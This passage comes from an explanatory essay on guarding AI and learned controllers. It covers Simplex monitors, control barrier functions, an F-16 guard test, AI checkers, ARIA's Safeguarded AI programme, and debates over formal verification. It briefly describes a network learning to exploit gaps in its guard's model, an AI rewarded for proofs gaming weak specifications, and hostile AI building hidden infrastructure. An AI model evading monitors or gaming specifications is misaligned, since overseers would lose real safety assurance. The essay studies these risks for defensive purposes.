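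If the recovery region is much smaller than it could be, the guard will interrupt the network too often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addressed this for mobile robots by providing several safe controllers and calculating a region to suit the current situation. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than a tenth of the time between commands.

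A monitor also fails if it reads the same broken sensor as the network. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists shared sensors, power, processors and memory among the things a safety case for a Simplex system must examine. The case must also show that the monitor detects hazards early enough and that the fallback can keep the machine safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore treats Simplex as an addition to testing and verification, which supply the monitor's thresholds and constraints.

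### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

Simplex is abrupt. In the example, the network has full control of the car at 43.3 metres and none at 43.1. Engineers can make the change gradual with a *control barrier function*. This is a function h of the machine's state that is at least 0 wherever the state counts as safe. In every safe state, some available command must also satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. If α is 0.5 per second, h may fall at a rate of up to half its current value per second. It can fall quickly while it is large, but it may not fall at all once it reaches 0. Even if h always falls as fast as the rule allows, it shrinks as e^(−αt), which approaches 0 but never becomes negative. A machine that starts in the safe region and obeys the rule therefore stays there.

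The obvious choice of h for the car is the distance d to the wall, but this does not work. A car 1 metre from the wall at 20 metres per second has a positive d, and no command can save it. A better choice subtracts the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/(2a),

where a is the strongest possible braking. If the car brakes at a rate u, then

dh/dt = −v(1 − u/a).

Under full braking, u equals a and h stays constant, because the stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the car uses up the road. Combining this equation with the rule gives the least braking that the guard can accept:

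u ≥ a(1 − αh/v).

With v = 20, a = 5 and α = 0.5, the guard works like this:

| Distance to the wall | h | What the guard allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | accelerating at up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | holding the speed or braking |
| 60 m | 20 m | braking at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 0 m | full braking at 5 m/s² |

This kind of guard is called a *safety filter*. It usually leaves the network's command unchanged if it obeys the rule, and otherwise substitutes the closest command that does. Finding that command takes calculation at every step, and Jäger and colleagues note that such filters can also cause chattering, in which commands jump rapidly back and forth.

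The guarantee depends on the value of a. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop. A car that starts full braking at 40 metres will hit the wall at about 9 metres per second, or 32 kilometres an hour. The algebra is still correct, but the assumed value of a was too high. An engineer can use a lower value from the start, which adds a margin and makes the car drive more cautiously on dry days.

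### Guarding an F-16

Some military jets already carry a guard that predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain. If that path leads to a crash, the guard takes full control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a gentler guard based on control barrier functions. To their knowledge, nobody had used one on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft before. They tested it in September 2024 with the US Air Force's test pilot school on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The guard supervised a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits, although an AI can also fly the VISTA.

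An aircraft has no simple formula for its stopping distance, so the guard calculates h by simulation. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began its safe manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, at that moment. It then takes the smallest margin to any limit along that path and checks that the aircraft would complete the turn within the simulated time. For the car, simulating full braking gives the same h as the formula, because d − v²/(2a) is the gap left when the car has stopped.

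The guard then mixes the pilot's command with the command for the safe turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × safe turn, with λ = e^(−βh).

The constant β determines how early the guard starts to intervene. λ is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot flies normally, and reaches 1 at the limit, where the guard has full control. When λ is 0.9 and the safe turn requires no roll, a pilot's command to roll at 40 degrees per second towards forbidden airspace produces a roll of 4 degrees per second. Mixing the commands avoids calculating how h responds to each part of the aircraft's state, which ordinary safety filters have to do and which becomes too slow for a complex model.

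The limits also interact. In a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, the load factor is 1/cos φ and the radius is V²/(g tan φ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres per second, a 60-degree bank gives a load factor of 2 and a radius of about 2.4 kilometres. A 75-degree bank cuts the radius to 1.1 kilometres, which lets the pilot fly closer to a boundary, but it raises the load factor to 3.9, just under a limit of 4.

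| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor from 0.2 to 4 | pulled hard on the stick | the command stayed within the limits, but the measured load factor overshot slightly |
| Altitude from 18,700 to 22,700 feet | tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | the aircraft stayed inside, bouncing gently near the limits |
| Airspace boundary | flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | the aircraft turned parallel to the boundary and stayed inside |
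| Boundary and altitude floor | approached both at once | the aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up |
| Boundary, altitude floor and load factor | attacked the limits repeatedly, for ten minutes in one test | the position limits held, and the load factor again overshot slightly |

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points, flown over five flights, as successes. Strictly speaking, the overshoots of the load factor limit are counterexamples to the specification, though they were only fractions of a g. The guard enforced the limit by capping the command, which would have been enough if the aircraft had responded as smoothly as the model, but its real response was more complicated. A slightly lower cap would have left enough margin.

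The model also treats the aircraft as a point, ignores wind, and assumes that the nose always points exactly along the flight path. The guard did not control airspeed, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

On their own, fourteen clean trials would show only that the failure rate is below about 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, even if they were independent random draws from normal use. Most of the assurance comes from the mathematics, and the flights mainly test whether the model is good enough. The mathematics does not depend on who gives the commands, so it should apply to an AI pilot too. But a network trained to get past the guard might learn to exploit something the model leaves out, such as wind, as the Go attackers exploited rings.

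### When the guard itself needs AI

The monitor in the car example needs the distance to the wall. A radar could supply it, but recognising a child behind a parked van probably takes a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, accept that a guard for perception may therefore have to use AI, although they prefer conventional components where possible. Such a guard should be as different as possible from the component it checks.

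Suppose a car's main network misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and the guard misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, both miss only one pedestrian in a million. But the pedestrians that the main network misses may be hard to detect with any camera. If the guard misses half of those, the combined rate is one in 20,000, only half the rate without a guard. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that such shared failures are common in learned components, and that using different kinds of sensor or algorithm reduces them.

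Bloomfield and Rushby think that products built around a language model cannot be dependable without outside checks. Conventional software can check some outputs. For other tasks, an engineer can run the model several times with slightly different inputs and compare the answers, for example to look for bias. Often the checker will have to be another AI, and Bloomfield and Rushby want such checkers to be "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor".

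That condition is hard to meet for a general agent that works at a computer. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that specifying and checking correct behaviour for such an agent is not easy. Byrnes makes a similar point about missing specifications. The agent may also lack a safe fallback. A car can usually brake, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished.

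Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers should build systems that use AI models safely instead of trying to align the models. This is good advice for people building cars or logistics programs, because engineers can list the hazards. But a guard for a general agent would need much of the judgement about acceptable behaviour that alignment researchers are trying to give the agent.

### World model, specification and verifier

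Conventional software can check mathematical proofs very reliably. Finding a proof can take years, but a small program can check that each step follows from the ones before. Someone who distrusts an AI can therefore still use its proofs.

David Dalrymple and colleagues built a safety proposal on this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* provides a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model. For an AI that balances an electricity grid, the world model would describe power stations, demand and weather. The specification might limit the chance of a blackout to one in a million per day.

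In the same year, Dalrymple became the first director of a programme to develop the idea at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The plan, which Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, laid out, calls for a stronger guarantee than evaluations and red-teaming can give:

for every starting condition C in a stated set, P(harm | C) ≤ p.

This combines a worst-case guarantee over the starting conditions with a probabilistic guarantee about what happens next. The grid would have to meet the limit from every starting state in the set, including those where a large power station has already failed. The world model can also include quantities with no known probabilities. If engineers know only that demand will be between two values, the proof has to hold for every value in that range.

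Dalrymple wanted to build a "gatekeeper" from several AI systems. Some would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would audit the result. Others would search for proofs. A further training process would turn a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify. By the end of the programme, Dalrymple hoped to show AI improving on existing operations in at least one narrow area, such as electricity grids or clinical trials, where full use could be worth billions of pounds.

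Dalrymple also hoped to change the incentives for AI companies and governments. If they believed that gatekeepers could make advanced AI safe within 15 years, and could deliver more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime, they might agree to use powerful models only behind gatekeepers.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

ARIA has since changed much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the machine-learning part, which would have given £18 million to a single organisation. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that leading AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon gain most of the necessary skills anyway. He had also thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would be chosen.

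ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of projects on physical systems such as grids and supply chains, and moved its main applications to cybersecurity. The June 2026 version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains that ARIA had wanted to show that companies could offer powerful AI through gatekeepers instead of general-purpose chat services, but companies made high-risk models openly available sooner than it had expected. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

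Ammann's new plan in *Safeguarded AI*, from May 2026, moves the £18 million to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann acknowledges that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. He points to an earlier US programme in which software with machine-checked proofs withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. However, the work of proving grew too quickly with the size of the software.

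Gatekeepers for physical systems remain a longer-term aim. Ammann describes one design with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and a proof about the three together. This is Simplex with a more ambitious model of the surroundings. AI could also train neural certificates, like those in the 2026 verification competition, to serve as h does in the braking example. Finding a suitable h for a complex machine may be very hard, but checking that a proposed h obeys the rule is much easier.

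The programme has £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. So far, ARIA has described plans and preparatory work but has not yet reported a working gatekeeper or a measured safety bound. A project team studying medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising applications. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theoretical work at several universities, which should together produce a dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages.

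The first cybersecurity call closed on 1 July 2026. In early December, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still said the winners would be named "in the coming months". A second call was then open for teams that will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles. Another team will attack each finished system.

### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification would not provide strong guarantees against the main threats from AI in the near term, because a proof applies to symbols rather than to the physical world. For example, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool could show that the design had no internal errors, but not that the landing would succeed. By one estimate that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the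 risk of failure on Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of that risk.

Any guarantee about the physical world would therefore cover, at best, a rough approximation of it. Engineers do estimate how likely a bridge or a drone is to fail, but Dickson insists that these estimates are not guarantees. No maker of driverless cars has proved that its cars cannot crash, despite strong incentives to do so.

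Dickson also thinks the most important harms are too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed limiting the risk that a DNA synthesis machine produces something harmful. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person might mean simulating a whole human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of its life. The modellers would also need data about the body's starting state, and a map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Misinformation is hard even to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context.

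Dickson also shares Littlewood and Strigini's concern that a product may differ from its description in the proof. A buyer would have to rule out manufacturing defects and back doors. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether the company is running the system the proof describes.

### The proponents' replies

Steve Omohundro, who with Max Tegmark had proposed provably safe systems in 2023, accepted many of these points but drew different conclusions. He wants engineers to design new systems so that proofs about them are manageable, rather than try to verify arbitrary ones. Intel did something similar when it filled the unused cells in the Pentium's table, which made the table easier to reason about.

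Omohundro also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary conditions on Earth, and that engineers' models rest on it. Another participant replied that engineers mostly do not derive their models from fundamental physics, but use approximations that suit one application, measure what they cannot calculate, and add generous margins. The bolt example supports this view, since the friction number K comes from tests on greased hardware.

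But the bolt also shows that Dickson asks for too much detail. Its rating is useful even though nobody simulates its atoms, because the designer uses a range for the preload that covers most of the error. A world model can be crude if its errors overstate the danger, but it must include everything that matters, and the Electra's model left out broken engine mounts.

A cautious specification can also remove the need for a model that nobody knows how to build. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could refuse every sequence that is not on an approved list, and engineers could prove that its software follows the list without simulating a human body. Biologists would still have to judge which sequences to approve, and the machine would be useless for much new research.

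Omohundro's main aim was narrower than some of Dickson's targets. He wanted to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, using software without security holes and hardware that does not leak secret keys. A commenter had asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown fault in someone else's database through a series of innocent-looking requests. Under Omohundro's approach, engineers would verify the database instead of the program. This task is much clearer, but engineers would have to do it for every target that matters. Another commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere out of reach. Omohundro agreed that hidden AI systems were a potentially huge problem and thought the most dangerous period would be before verified infrastructure was in place.

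### What changes when AI writes the proofs

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought that major support for verification against serious AI threats would come only with superintelligence, if at all. AI already helps a great deal with verifying software. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes AI agents that proved all 4,257 lemmas, or intermediate results, in four core modules of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that run in parallel. One agent drafted each proof, and another repaired it using error messages from the proof checker Coq. A lemma counted as proved only when Coq accepted the proof. The work took about 380 hours, or five minutes per lemma, and needed no human help once started.

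The effort needed to prove things about software is therefore becoming a much weaker objection. It is also becoming more practical to harden many targets, as Omohundro wants, and to prove a system correct again after every update.

Even if proofs become easier to produce, the specification can still be wrong. Suppose the specification for a sorting program says only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. An AI that is rewarded for finished proofs may well find such gaps. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", and ARIA is funding tools that help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions in specifications.

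AI can also help experts write world models, so Dickson's objection about modelling may weaken too, but more slowly, because someone still has to compare the model with measurements. Coq would accept a correct proof about the braking car that assumes a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, even if bad weather made the real rate lower. Matching a proof to an actual machine also takes inspection or secure hardware, and Ammann lists this among the problems that still need work.

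Ammann also plans monitors that compare what happens in use with the world model's predictions. Such a monitor could detect that a car is slowing less than expected and signal the guard to brake earlier. The monitor would miss any harm that nobody had put into the model or the specification.
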